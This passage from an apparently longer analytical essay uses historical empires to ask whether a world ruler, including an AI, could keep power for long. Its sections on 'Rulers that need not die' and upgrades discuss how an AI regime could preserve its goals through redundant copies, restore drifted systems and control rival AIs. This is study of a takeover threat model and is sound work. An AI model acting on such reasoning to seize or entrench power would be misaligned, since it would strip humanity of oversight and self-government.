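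The studies also count different things. Ciliberti treats Rome and Byzantium as a single empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. Kemp compiled the list behind Scheffer's main result from experts' usual dates, as he explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024). In that list, an "end" can mean anything from the collapse of a whole society to a coup that changed the dynasty. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts the project, has since recorded the data under a stricter definition, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years.

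In both results, an empire's risk of collapse stays about the same after its first two centuries, so neither implies a maximum age. At Arbesman's rate, an empire has a 63% chance of lasting a century and a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. With Ciliberti's mean, the chances are 71% and 3%. A world ruler who faced the same risks as past empires would therefore probably last several generations, but almost certainly not millennia.

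### Overstretch

The best-known explanation of imperial decline is "imperial overstretch", which the historian Paul Kennedy described in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). In his account, a state with a strong economy acquires territories and allies, and then has to defend them. Other economies eventually grow faster. The leading state then needs a larger share of its income to defend the same territories and allies, so it has less to invest, and its economy falls further behind.

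Kenneth Boulding, an economist, had earlier described how distance adds to the problem. In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), he argued that a state is strongest at home and loses a certain amount of military strength with each mile its forces travel. If its strength at home is *A*, a rival's strength at home is *B*, and the state loses *c* for every thousand kilometres, it can defeat the rival up to a distance of

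(A − B)/c thousand kilometres.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 60 and *c* is 10. The state can then win up to 4,000 kilometres from home. If its rivals grow to 80, it can win only within 2,000 kilometres, even though it is as strong as before. It can no longer meet any commitments between 2,000 and 4,000 kilometres away, which is what Kennedy calls overstretch. If two rivals attack at once and the state divides its forces equally, it has only 50 to send against each and can't defeat even a rival with 60 on its home ground.

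Spain under Philip II is one of Kennedy's main cases. Philip fought the Ottomans, the Dutch, the English and the French, often several at once. He inherited debts of about 20 million ducats in 1556 and left about 100 million when he died in 1598. By then, interest took roughly two-thirds of the crown's revenue, and Philip had stopped payments to his bankers four times.

Spain lost its place as Europe's leading power because of overstretch, and it had to recognize Dutch independence in 1648. But Taagepera's figures show that its empire grew from 7.1 million square kilometres in 1640 to 13.7 million in 1780. Spain lost most of this land only between 1810 and 1830, after Napoleon invaded and removed its king. An overstretched empire can evidently keep most of its land for two centuries if nobody else can take it.

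Events after 1991 damaged Kennedy's reputation as a forecaster. In his book he had warned that the United States risked overstretch, and he had expected Japan to keep rising. Instead the Soviet Union broke up, Japan stagnated, and the American economy boomed while military spending fell from about 6% of national income in the mid-1980s to about 3% in 2000. In 2002 Kennedy himself marvelled at how cheaply the United States had become the only superpower.

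The Soviet collapse fits Kennedy's theory better, since the Soviet Union probably spent 15% or more of its output on its armed forces. But Kennedy had doubted that Moscow would accept decline gracefully, and it gave up its empire with little fighting. The deeper criticism is that the theory doesn't specify in advance how much commitment is too much, so a historian can call any fallen empire overstretched and conclude that any surviving one had enough resources.

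Under this formula, whether one ruler could hold the whole world depends on *c*. The farthest place on Earth is about 20,000 kilometres away, so with *c* at 10 the ruler would have to be stronger than any rebel by 200, twice the state's entire strength in the example. If *c* fell to 2, the original strengths of 100 and 60 would be enough. Bases near the trouble and cheap sea transport both reduce *c*. An AI that could build machines and run copies of itself in every region would hardly need to send forces anywhere. It would also face no faster-growing foreign powers, unless it allowed a region to become one.

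### Empires without an agreed heir

Some empires broke up because their rulers died. Alexander the Great conquered the Persian Empire in about a decade, then died in Babylon in 323 BCE, aged 32. His heirs were a half-brother who was unfit to rule and a son born after his death. His generals governed in their names and fought one another. Alexander's mother, Olympias, had the half-brother killed in 317 BCE, and Cassander, a general's son who had seized Macedonia, had the boy killed about seven years later. After some forty years of war, three main kingdoms remained, based in Egypt, Asia and Macedonia.

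The Frankish rule of succession traditionally divided a king's lands among his sons, which had already led to one partition in 511. Charlemagne left an undivided empire of 1.2 million square kilometres in 814 only because a single legitimate son outlived him. That son, Louis the Pious, left three sons, who fought after he died in 840 and agreed in 843 to split the empire. The largest part covered 350,000 square kilometres by Taagepera's estimate, less than a third of Charlemagne's empire.

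The Mongols chose their great khan at an assembly of princes and nobles. When Möngke Khan died in 1259, two of his brothers, Kublai and Ariq Böke, each held an assembly and claimed the title. Kublai won the civil war in 1264, but by then the western Mongol states were acting independently and had begun to fight each other. Taagepera still counts the empire as one polity until 1309, although no single agent was in command of it. He estimates that it grew from 20 million square kilometres in 1260 to 24 million in 1309, when its parts formally reunited for the last time. In 1310 he divides it into four states, the largest with 11 million.

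### How primogeniture protected kings

Any mortal ruler who wants loyal supporters faces a dilemma. If there is no heir, supporters don't know who will reward them after the ruler's death, so they prepare for a fight and may strike first. If there is an heir, the heir has a strong reason to remove the ruler early. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed that primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, solves both problems, because everyone knows who comes next and a son is usually young enough to wait.

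*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) tested this on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. It compared primogeniture with election, usually by nobles choosing within a royal family, and with agnatic seniority, under which the ruler's brothers inherit before his sons. It counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

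| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Depositions per 100 years of rule | 0.7 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Average age gap between ruler and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

Perhaps only kings who were already secure could introduce primogeniture, so Kokkonen and Sundell compared different periods within the same state and accounted for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and whether the previous ruler had been deposed. The risk of deposition was still 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. They also found that kings succeeded by brothers were at least four times as likely to be deposed as kings succeeded by sons. This comparison is partly circular, because a usurper who deposes a king usually keeps the king's son off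 the throne.

*Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020) gives further evidence that successions substantially raised the risk of civil war, although primogeniture reduced it. The study covered 28 states over 800 years and used rulers' natural deaths to test the effect of succession, because rivals don't choose when those deaths happen.

Primogeniture may also have helped whole states survive. Of the 19 states that always had it, ten still existed in 1801. Foreign enemies had conquered only one of the other nine, and most of the remaining eight had joined another state through a dynastic union. All 11 states that never adopted primogeniture lost their independence, nine of them by conquest. Kokkonen and Sundell call this evidence tentative. At first, primogeniture made it more likely that foreigners would depose the king, perhaps because it put inexperienced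 sons on the throne. The advantage appeared only after two or three centuries.

However, an empire can survive the loss of many rulers. According to a study cited in *Power laws in the Roman Empire*, 43 of 69 Roman emperors died violently, but the empire in the west still lasted about five centuries after Augustus founded it. Rome is therefore good evidence that one person could rarely rule safely for long, but not that so much territory couldn't be kept under one government.

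### From past empires to a general limit

The 168 empires in Ciliberti's list provide fewer than 168 independent tests, because many of their failures had a common cause. In Taagepera's tables, Mongol conquest ended the Song, Jurchen, Khwarizm and Tufan (Tibetan) empires within a century. Empires were also linked when one formed from the remains of another and inherited its territory, institutions and enemies.

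Many empires also fell to rivals that a world ruler would not have. In the simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, neighbours annexed about 70% of all states, and the rest collapsed from within. If real empires lasted 300 years on average and 70% of the risk came from neighbours, an empire without neighbours would last 1,000 years on average.

That estimate is probably too generous for the biggest empires. In the same simulation, few rivals were strong enough to invade the largest empires, but all of them collapsed from within. Their populations grew until there were too few elite positions for everyone who expected one. The simulation assumes this mechanism, so it can't confirm that the mechanism brought down real empires. But it shows how an empire could outgrow all its rivals without lasting any longer. To apply the mechanism to an AI, a sceptic would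 have to identify what would take the place of ambitious nobles. Human officials might play that role if the AI relied on them.

A unified world would still face natural disasters and changes in climate. Ciliberti suspects that rare shocks, such as invasions and major changes in climate, ended many large empires. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist who worked with Scheffer, thinks that droughts and catastrophes are often just triggers, and that their effect depends on the condition of the society they strike. A world ruler could send grain from one region to another during a local drought, but nobody outside could help in a global disaster.

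The most important difference is that these empires had mortal rulers and so faced repeated successions, which a ruler that never died would avoid. With an average reign of 21.6 years, a dynasty that practised primogeniture went through about 14 successions in 300 years. If it had a 95% chance of surviving each one, it had only a 49% chance of surviving them all. With average reigns of 12.4 years, as in the elective monarchies, it would have faced about 24 successions and had a 29% chance of surviving them all.

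### Rulers that need not die

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. The main reasons they give for why past regimes did not last include foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and social changes that favoured new values. They argue that an institution run by AGI could avoid all of these if it had enough power to defend itself.

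The first step is to preserve the goals. A king can't copy his wishes exactly into his son's mind, but a computer can store an AI's goals as digital data, keep several copies in different places, and compare them regularly. If one copy differs from the rest, the computer restores it to match the majority.

Suppose the goals take up a billion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of changing by accident each day. A single copy would pick up about one error a day. With three copies, an error survives only if the same bit changes in at least two of them on the same day. The daily chance of that is about 3 × (10^−9)^2 for each bit, so a lasting error would occur about once every 900,000 years. With five copies, the average wait would be about 270 trillion years. The calculation assumes that errors in different copies are independent. Someone who broke into the system could change all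 the copies at once, so the copies would also need protection from sabotage.

Something must also act on the preserved goals. Finnveden and colleagues propose that AGI systems could do this, and that the institution could restore those systems from saved versions if their behaviour began to drift. Shulman had earlier proposed the same plan for emulations, over a much shorter period. Restoring saved versions would remove both parts of the human ruler's dilemma, because supporters would have no ruler's death to prepare for and a restored copy with the same goals would gain nothing by taking over early.

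Even if all of this works, it shows only that such a regime is possible. The argument also assumes an institution already has secure control, so it addresses the claim that world rule could not last, but not the claim that nobody could establish it.

### Upgrades as successions

A ruler that never dies may still have to replace itself. Its hardware will wear out, its methods will become outdated, and it may meet problems it is not intelligent enough to solve. Moving the same program to new hardware is simple, because the ruler can check that every bit is identical. Building a more capable successor is harder, because the successor has to be different. Comparing bits can confirm that the successor has the same written goals, but not that it will interpret them the same way.

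Each upgrade therefore raises the problem of succession again. The old system has to judge a successor that is better at planning, and possibly at hiding its intentions. If the old system keeps the power to switch off the new one, it may later use that power wrongly because it can't follow the new one's reasoning, but without that power it can't correct a mistake. A slight difference between the successor's goals and its predecessor's is enough to make the successor dangerous, even if it doesn't want power for itself as a crown prince might.

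How much this matters depends on the risk at each upgrade and the number of upgrades. If each has a probability *q* of changing the ruler's goals in an important way, the chance that they survive *k* upgrades is

(1 − q)^k.

If each upgrade carries a 1% risk and there is one upgrade a year, the original goals have a 37% chance of surviving a century. If the risk is one in 10,000, the chance is 99% for a century and 37% for 10,000 years. Nobody knows what *q* would be for a superintelligence. It could test each successor for decades, change one small part at a time, and keep earlier versions to compare their decisions. But the risks of different upgrades may be related, because a flaw in the tests could let the same kind of mistake through every time.

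The ruler could avoid the risk by refusing to upgrade. Past states rarely had that option, because rivals who adopted better weapons and institutions would have overtaken them. A world ruler without rivals could keep the same mind for as long as that mind could handle whatever happened. It could also use more capable systems for narrow tasks, such as medical research, without letting them govern. But it would then have powerful subordinates it did not fully understand. If it forbade those as well, it would have to meet every new disease, disaster or rebellion with the abilities it had when it took power.

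## Unifications that lasted: Qin-Han China and Tokugawa Japan

The histories of China and Japan fit badly with the view that large unions must dissolve. China broke up several times over two thousand years, but new rulers kept reuniting it and governing it in much the same way. In Japan, the Tokugawa family kept about 260 regional lords in check from 1603 to 1867, although it directly governed only a small part of the country.

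### How Qin governed China

Several kingdoms fought for control of China until Qin, in the far west, won in 221 BCE. Scheidel (2007), in *From the ‘Great Convergence’ to the ‘First Great Divergence’*, describes the reforms that made Qin strong. It broke the power of its hereditary nobles and reorganized its land into 31 uniform districts for conscription. It ranked the whole population in 18 grades and rewarded success in war. It registered households in groups of five and ten, whose members had to watch one another and shared the blame for one another's crimes.

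Qin conquered its last six rivals between 230 and 221 BCE and extended this system to all of China. The court divided the country into 36 commanderies, subdivided them into counties, and appointed the officials who ran them. Posts were no longer hereditary, so officials had less to gain from building a local following. The government also imposed a single script, coinage, and set of weights and measures, which made reports from different commanderies easier to compare.

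The reforms reached remote places. At Liye in Hunan, archaeologists found more than 38,000 pieces of wood at the site of a Qin county town. Zheng (2024) studies one of them, a tablet with instructions for officials on which new characters and terms to use.

### Why Qin fell and Han lasted

The First Emperor died in 210 BCE. His chancellor and the court eunuch Zhao Gao drove the crown prince to suicide and put a younger son on the throne. In 209 BCE 900 conscripts rebelled, others joined them, and by the end of 207 BCE the dynasty had effectively fallen.

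A disputed succession doesn't explain why so many people were ready to revolt. *China, imperial* (2016) argues that they rose against the government because its effective bureaucracy could mobilize so many of them for war and labour. *State Power and Governance in Early Imperial China* (2024) instead emphasizes lasting weaknesses, including poor communication between offices and a lack of resources in local governments. The Liye documents support this second view. Ma (2021) shows that officials in the newly conquered county failed to put enough unfree labourers to work on farms, as policy seems to have required. Both accounts could be right, since a court that demands more than its counties can supply will exhaust the people and still not get what it needs.

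Scheidel also argues that Qin had developed its harsh methods during long wars against equal rivals. Once it had conquered them, the pressure that had held the system together was gone, and keeping the same methods provoked resistance. The First Emperor still had enemies on the northern steppe, but he came closer than most rulers to having no rivals left, and his dynasty outlived him by only about three years. This counts against the idea that a ruler without competitors is automatically safe, though less so for a ruler that doesn't need to conscript its subjects.

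The Han dynasty, which ruled from 202 BCE to 220 CE with one interruption, kept the office of emperor, the registers, the written laws and the appointed officials. It also kept convict labour, which Korolkov finds was common under both dynasties. But the first Han emperor governed only the west through officials and gave most of the east to kings, who were soon nearly all his relatives. His successors lowered the land tax to a thirtieth of the harvest. They took at least half a century to bring the kings under control, and had to defeat a revolt by seven of them in 154 BCE.

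Han administration was extensive for its time. The census of 2 CE recorded 59.6 million people. Scheidel's figures imply about 120,000 civilian officials, or one for every 500 people. Rome had roughly a quarter as many officials in 400 CE. Even low-ranking Han officials served outside their home provinces. The system eventually failed when provincial commanders became warlords and divided the country.

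### How much of the time China was united

Estimates of how long China was united depend on how much territory a dynasty had to control to count as unifying it. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of 1,142 years out of 2,132 between 221 BCE and 1911, or 54%. Scheidel's stricter count includes only years when one government held all the land Qin held at its greatest extent, which gives 936 of 2,220 years, or 42%. The lands Rome ruled in 14 CE were united for only about 350 years, or 18% of the time since, and for none of the past sixteen centuries.

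China therefore refutes the claim that a large union can't form again once broken, but it doesn't show that a single agent can hold one continuously. China was divided for most of the 370 years after 220 CE, and the later dynasties were new rulers that had often destroyed the previous ones. The methods of government lasted much longer than any ruler who used them. Similarly, if an AI's world government collapsed, a different agent might be the one to rebuild it.

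### Taxes after the collapse

Rome and Han China were similar in area and population, and both lost half their territory to invaders. According to Scheidel's *Escape from Rome*, Rome ruled more than 80% of Europe's people, but no later European power ruled more than about 20%. The book examines seven later chances to rebuild a European empire, from the eastern Roman reconquests of the sixth century to Napoleon, and concludes that small changes in events would not have produced one in any of these cases.

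*Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (Koyama 2021) summarizes one of the book's explanations, that each new Chinese dynasty could restore the land tax, whereas the Roman tax system gradually disappeared from western Europe. European kings who could not count or tax their subjects had to bargain with landowners for soldiers. In northern China, by contrast, foreign conquerors rebuilt the tax registers in the late fifth and sixth centuries, and the revenue paid for the larger armies that reunited the country in 589.

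This explains how China reunified better than it explains why, since it leaves open why the registers survived in one place and were lost in the other. Scheidel suggests that it may have mattered whether conquerors paid their soldiers in goods or in land, since a soldier with his own land depends less on the ruler. He looks for the deeper causes in geography, especially distance from the steppe.

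### Threats from one side or several

Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, argue that the direction of attack was decisive. Before 1800 every major invasion of China came from the north, while Western Europe faced weaker attacks from several sides, by Vikings, Arabs, Magyars and others. In their model, a ruler has one capital and, as in Boulding's model, an army that weakens with distance from it.

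In a simplified example, a continent yields a total revenue of 150, and an army of strength *M* costs *M*². The army must reach the frontier at least as strong as the invaders, and it loses 10 in strength if it crosses half the continent. Placing the capital on the frontier avoids this loss only if there is just one frontier to defend.

| Threat | One empire, with revenue of 150 | Two states, with revenue of 75 each |
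|---|---|---|
| Strength 10, from one side | Spends 10² = 100 and survives | The frontier state needs 100 and fails |
| Strength 6, from both sides | Needs (6 + 10)² = 256 and fails | Each spends 6² = 36 and survives |
| Strength 6, from both sides, but crossing half the continent costs only 1 | Spends (6 + 1)² = 49 and survives | Each spends 36 and survives |

A strong threat from one side therefore favours an empire, and weaker threats from both sides favour separate states, unless armies remain effective far from their base. The model also assumes that the empire can't post equal armies at both ends, because the general of the second army might break away. If the generals were loyal, the empire could defend itself for 72, as the two states do.

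Ko and colleagues tested the argument on about two thousand years of Chinese records, divided into decades. Each additional nomadic attack was associated with a chance of unity that was 1.2 percentage points lower in the same decade but 6.3 to 8.3 points higher in the long run. China suffered about 2.5 attacks per decade, so the effect was considerable. Drought could have confounded the result, because it drove nomads to raid and also weakened Chinese governments, but the estimate changed little when they controlled for it. They had no comparable data for Europe. Steppe peoples also united China more directly, as the Mongols and the Manchus each conquered the whole country.

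A world ruler would have no such frontier and, in the model, would need no army. But Spolaore's work on defence implies that its regions would also lose one reason to stay together.

### A simulation of terrain

Another explanation is that mountains and seas divide Europe more than China. Critics reply that China is more mountainous. A third of its traditional farming region lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6% of Europe. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues built a simulation to test whether the position of the mountains matters more than their number.

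They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each about a day's walk from centre to corner, and made every one an independent state in 1000 BCE. The simulation then ran in five-year steps to 1500 CE:

1. Neighbouring cells may come into conflict, more often where the farmland is good.
2. If they belong to different states, the state with more productive land in total is more likely to win, and it takes the disputed cell. Rugged, hot or cold terrain makes a stalemate more likely.
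3. Cells on a state's border may break away, especially in difficult terrain and from states with long borders.

The unity index is the sum of the squares of each state's share of a region, so it is 1 for a single state and 0.2 for five equal ones. On average over 30 simulation runs, China's index passed 0.5 after about 1,500 years and was close to 1 by the end, when Europe's was still about 0.2.

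The position of the mountains mattered because the Alps and Pyrenees separate several areas of similar strength, whereas China's mountains lie mostly to the south and west of a large, fertile northern plain. Whoever united the plain could usually overpower everyone else. The distribution of fertile land had a similar effect on its own. In a version of the model with no obstacles to conquest, Europe still united a few centuries later than China, because its best land was more scattered. The two regions united at about the same pace only when all land was also equally productive.

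The simulation is good evidence that China was easier to conquer than Europe, but much weaker evidence about how rulers kept what they had conquered, because it has no officials, taxes or successions, and simulated China tends to stay united, unlike the real one. It also can't test a world state. Only cells that border another state can secede, so a state that covered the whole world could never lose territory.

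In all of these explanations, large unions depended on local conditions as well as size. A sceptic therefore can't infer from Europe's divisions that every territory that large must divide. Someone who expects a lasting world state can't rely on China's example either, because the Earth has oceans, many separate fertile regions and no single plain that dominates the rest.

### The Tokugawa and their lords

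Japan's rulers solved a different problem: how to keep control of lords they did not replace. Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated a coalition of rivals at Sekigahara in 1600 and became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603. The emperor remained in Kyoto with almost no power. Ieyasu took all the land of about 90 hostile lords and gave much of it to relatives and loyal followers, often placing them between lords he distrusted.

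Officials measured land in *koku* of rice, each roughly enough to feed one person for a year. Japan's land was worth 26 to 30 million koku. The shogun held about 4 million directly, or 15%, and he and his immediate retainers together held about a quarter. The lords held nearly all the rest. They collected their own taxes, ran their own courts and kept their own soldiers. The shogun demanded money and labour from them for castles and public works, but took no regular tax.

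The largest domain, Kaga, was worth about a million koku. More than a dozen of the greatest lords outside the Tokugawa camp would therefore have had to combine to match the shogun and his retainers, and the shogunate's rules made this difficult:

- **Alternate attendance.** From 1635 the shogunate required lords to spend alternate periods, usually a year each, in their domains and in Edo, the shogun's capital (now Tokyo).
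- **Hostages.** A lord's wife and heir had to live in Edo permanently. Guards on the main roads looked for guns going towards the city and women leaving it.
- **Castles and marriages.** From 1615 a lord could generally keep only one castle, and needed permission to repair it or to arrange a marriage with another lord's family. In 1619 Fukushima Masanori, who had fought for Ieyasu at Sekigahara, lost a domain of nearly 500,000 koku for repairing his castle without proper permission.
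- **Disarmament.** Ieyasu's predecessor, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, had begun confiscating farmers' swords in 1588. The Tokugawa kept fighting a privilege of the samurai, though many villages had guns for hunting and scaring off animals.
- **Foreign contact.** In the 1630s the shogunate banned Japanese people from travelling abroad and expelled the Portuguese. It confined Dutch and Chinese traders to Nagasaki, which it ran itself, and let three domains handle relations with Korea, the Ryukyu Islands and the Ainu people of the north. Most lords could therefore no longer get weapons or allies from overseas.

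Historians commonly put the cost of attendance at half to three-quarters of a domain's cash spending, though estimates vary between domains. Most of this went on mansions and staff in Edo. The journey cost much less, even though a great lord might travel with more than a thousand people. The money paid for a system that kept the lords under supervision, and they might otherwise have spent it on soldiers.

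The shogunate valued this control more than revenue. In 1722 the shogun Yoshimune was short of money and asked the lords for rice worth 1% of their assessed harvests. In return, he halved the time they had to spend in Edo. About eight years later he gave up the rice and restored full attendance.

No lord seriously threatened the shogunate by force between 1615 and the 1860s. The last large rebellion before the 1860s, at Shimabara in 1637–38, came mainly from peasants, many of them Christians, and the lords helped to crush it. The Tokugawa also kept branch families that could supply an heir if the main line had none, and the shogun Yoshimune came from one of them. Fifteen shoguns held office over 264 years, about twice the median duration that Taagepera found for large polities.

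Japan therefore shows that a ruler can dominate a country for centuries with little administration and without loyal subordinates. Many of the lords descended from men who had fought against Ieyasu. The shogunate needed to know where the lords were, whom they married and what they fortified, but not how they taxed each village.

### How Tokugawa rule ended

In 1853 the United States sent warships to demand that Japan open its ports. The shogunate could not defeat them. It consulted the lords and then signed treaties that many of them opposed, which exposed its weakness and gave its opponents a cause. In 1862 the shogunate cut the lords' required attendance at Edo to about 100 days every three years and let the hostages go home, partly so that lords could spend more on coastal defence. It lost control of the lords just as they were starting to rearm.

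Chōshū and Satsuma, two western domains whose lords had been on the losing side at Sekigahara, bought modern rifles from foreign merchants and formed an alliance in 1866. That year Chōshū defeated an army the shogunate had sent to punish it. The last shogun resigned in 1867, and his forces lost the civil war that followed.

The fall of the Tokugawa is weak evidence that world rule would also end, because a ruler of the whole world would not face foreign warships, and no rebel could buy rifles abroad. But Japanese lords with their own revenue and soldiers overthrew the shogunate, and a world ruler who let regional governments have their own revenue and soldiers too would run the same risk if the ruler's advantage over them shrank. The shogunate's finances had also been in trouble long before 1853, so it might have fallen eventually without foreign pressure.

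### From one country to the whole world

The Tokugawa method depends more on the number of lords than on the number of people. Japan had about 260 lords and 30 million people in the eighteenth century. At the same ratio, a world of eight billion would have about 69,000 lords, far too many for one city to host comfortably. A ruler could instead keep 260 lords and let each govern about 31 million people. They would be easier to supervise, but each would be much stronger, and fewer would need to combine to match the ruler.

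Hostages and expensive journeys also work only on people who care about their families and incomes, so they would be useless against a rival AI that cared about neither. Limits on fortresses and weapons would work better against such an AI, because they restrict what a rival can do regardless of what it wants.

Those limits lasted partly because military technology in Japan changed little for two centuries, so the shogunate knew to look for guns and castles. A world ruler could try to stop dangerous research everywhere, but it would have to recognize new weapons before they were ready, including kinds nobody had built before.

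## The growth of the largest states and predictions of a world state

Empires have kept breaking up for five thousand years, but the largest have become larger. The Mongols at their height held more than four times as much land as the Persians had, and the British later held about 50% more than the Mongols. If there is a limit to how much territory one government can hold, it has risen a great deal, and this is the strongest historical evidence against the sceptics.

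*Size and Duration of Empires* (Taagepera 1978) lists the world's three largest polities at regular intervals from 3000 BCE. The table shows the largest at selected dates, and its last two figures come from Taagepera (1997). The shares exclude Antarctica.

| Date | Largest polity | Area (million km²) | Share of the world's land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2800 BCE | Egypt | 0.25 | 0.2% |
| 1300 BCE | Egypt | 1.0 | 0.8% |
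| 500 BCE | Persia | 5.5 | 4% |
| 100 CE | Han China | 6.5 | 5% |
| 750 | Caliphate | 11 | 8% |
| 1200 | Jurchen | 2.3 | 2% |
| 1300 | Mongol Empire | 24 | 18% |
| 1500 | Ming China | 4.7 | 4% |
| 1920 | British Empire | 35.5 | 27% |
| 1995 | Russia | 17.1 | 13% |

Taagepera points out that records can only go up, so a list of record holders would show growth whatever the cause. The low points in the size of the largest polity are better evidence. Before 700 BCE no polity was larger than 1.3 million square kilometres, and since 500 BCE the largest has never been smaller than 2.3 million.

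Meanwhile, the number of independent polities has fallen. In *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimates that there were about half a million around 1500 BCE, most of them single villages. He counted 193 in 2005.

Most of those 193 are small, so Taagepera also calculated an "effective number" that gives more weight to large polities. If *p*1, *p*2 and so on are the polities' shares of the world's land, the effective number is

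N = 1/(p1² + p2² + ...).

The effective number of polities is the inverse of the unity index in the simulation of Chinese and European terrain. Three states with a half, a quarter and a quarter of the land count as 1/(0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²), or about 2.7 polities. By this measure the world had perhaps a million polities before the first states formed, about 600 around 500 BCE, 30 under the Mongols and 9 in 1925.

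### How the maximum rose while empires fell

Most large polities lasted only a century or two, so the maximum size could rise only if later empires extended further than earlier ones. This was possible because a fallen empire usually leaves its methods behind, as when the Han inherited Qin's registers and its system of appointed officials. In the formula for the limit on an empire's size, each improvement in these methods lowers *c*, the resources that control requires, and so raises the limit.

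Carneiro describes some early improvements in how chiefs controlled the neighbours they conquered. At first they left the defeated chiefs in office, and these chiefs broke away when they could. One broke away in the sixteenth century from Coosa, a large chiefdom in what is now Georgia. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia when the English arrived, had replaced his lesser chiefs with his own brothers and sons.

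Taagepera identifies two later breakthroughs: the Persians' use of provincial governors and relay stations and, much later, the telegraph. Early kings had no reliable way to give a governor power and take it back, and a messenger without relays covered at most 100 kilometres a day. The largest empires before 700 BCE therefore reached only about 650 kilometres, or a week's ride, from their centre. The Persians roughly doubled that distance, which quadrupled the area they could hold.

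Better methods explain how states could grow, but not why villages gave up their independence. Carneiro argues that war forced them to when the losers had nowhere to flee. In 1953 he lived with the Kuikuru of central Brazil. Their farming was more productive than that of the Incas, yet they lived in one independent village of about 145 people. When villages fought in the Amazon, the losers could clear new forest elsewhere. The river valleys of coastal Peru had desert on both sides, so the losers there had to stay and submit. Villages merged into chiefdoms, and chiefdoms conquered one another until some valleys had a single ruler.

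On this theory, the trend should continue, because states now claim almost all the Earth's land and a defeated people has nowhere left to settle. Colonies in space would again give defeated peoples somewhere to settle.

### Forecasts of a world state

In 1931 the sociologist Hornell Hart suggested that the areas of record-breaking land empires follow a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off as it approaches a ceiling. Raoul Naroll (1967), Marano (1973) and Carneiro (first in 1978) tried to predict when the process would end. Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, went back much further than the others, using 289 archaeological cases from the past 12,000 years, each coded for how politically integrated the society was.

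| Forecast | What it projects | Method | Date of a world state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Size of historical empires | Trend, assuming that some state will always be as large as the Soviet Union | Even chance by 2200 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of independent polities | Decline projected to one | About 2300 |
| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | Exponential growth | About 3500 |
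| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number by area | Exponential decline | Even chance by about 3800 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number by population | Exponential decline | Even chance by about 4300 |
| Peregrine and colleagues, 2004 | Political integration | Quadratic curve | By 5000 |

Carneiro returned to the question in 2004. In an interview printed with his lecture, he called the trend irresistible but said that a world state would take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands".

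The dates differ by 2,800 years, partly because the forecasters measured different things and partly because they chose different curves. But even with one measure and one curve, the answer depends heavily on the period. Suppose that the area of the largest polity grows by a constant percentage each year, from *S*1 in year *t*1 to *S*2 in year *t*2. If it continues at the same rate, it will cover all 133 million square kilometres of land in the year

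t2 + (t2 − t1) × ln(133/S2)/ln(S2/S1).

Applying this to pairs of dates from the first table gives the following results.

| Period | Largest polity covers all land in |
|---|---|
| 1500 to 1920 | 2200 |
| 2800 BCE to 1920 | 3200 |
| 500 BCE to 1920 | 3600 |
| 2800 BCE to 1995 | 4300 |
| 500 BCE to 1995 | 6500 |
| 1920 to 1995 | Never |

Replacing the British peak with Russia in 1995 delays the predicted date of a world state by 1,100 years if the period starts with Egypt, and by 2,900 years if it starts with Persia.

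Fitting a curve to the whole series is less arbitrary than picking two dates, but Taagepera found the same sensitivity. An exponential curve through the peaks up to 100 CE would give the three largest states all the world's land by 2200. A logistic curve through the peaks of the full series gives them only about three-quarters of it by 3000. The 1997 formula for the effective number by area, with *t* as the year CE, is

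N = 1300e^(−0.0019t),

which falls to 1 in about 3800. Historical values lie as much as ten times above or below this curve, and a band that wide would allow any date from about 2600 to 5000. Taagepera adds that extrapolation is not prediction, and that nobody has yet expressed in numbers the mechanisms behind the trend.

### Problems with measuring land

Many of the largest empires reached record size by claiming land where few people lived. Much of the Mongol Empire was steppe, and the British Empire included the Australian desert and the Canadian tundra. States have now divided up nearly all such land, so a new record would require taking territory from another state or merging with one.

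The trend largely disappears when Taagepera counts people instead of land. The effective number of polities by population had already fallen to about 5 by 100 CE, was about 5 again in the nineteenth century, and had risen to 15 by 1995. The territory of present-day China, which the Qing ruled, held 37% of humanity in 1800. The British Empire held only 23% in 1913, although it covered far more land. For almost two thousand years, the largest governments have not ruled a clearly growing share of the world's people.

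The record also depends on what counts as one polity. Taagepera includes Canada and Australia in the British Empire until 1945, although both had elected governments that ran their domestic affairs long before then. Without these two countries, the British peak would fall from 35.5 to 17.8 million square kilometres, and the Mongol Empire would have held the record since 1309. Taagepera's choice is defensible, since London's declaration of war in 1914 committed both countries to the war. But it means the series' peak measures a loose kind of supremacy, while the figures for ancient Egypt measure something closer to direct rule.

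A forecast of a world state is vague about what would be united. One authority could control the world's weapons while others controlled its money and courts. A graph of the largest states' areas over time doesn't show which kind of control is becoming more concentrated.

### What followed the forecasts

Naroll's assumption proved wrong within 25 years. The Soviet Union covered 22.3 million square kilometres when he made it, and Russia kept only 17.1 million after 1991. The effective number of polities by area rose from its lowest point in 1925 to 19 by 1990 and 24 by 1995. The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because colonies became independent.

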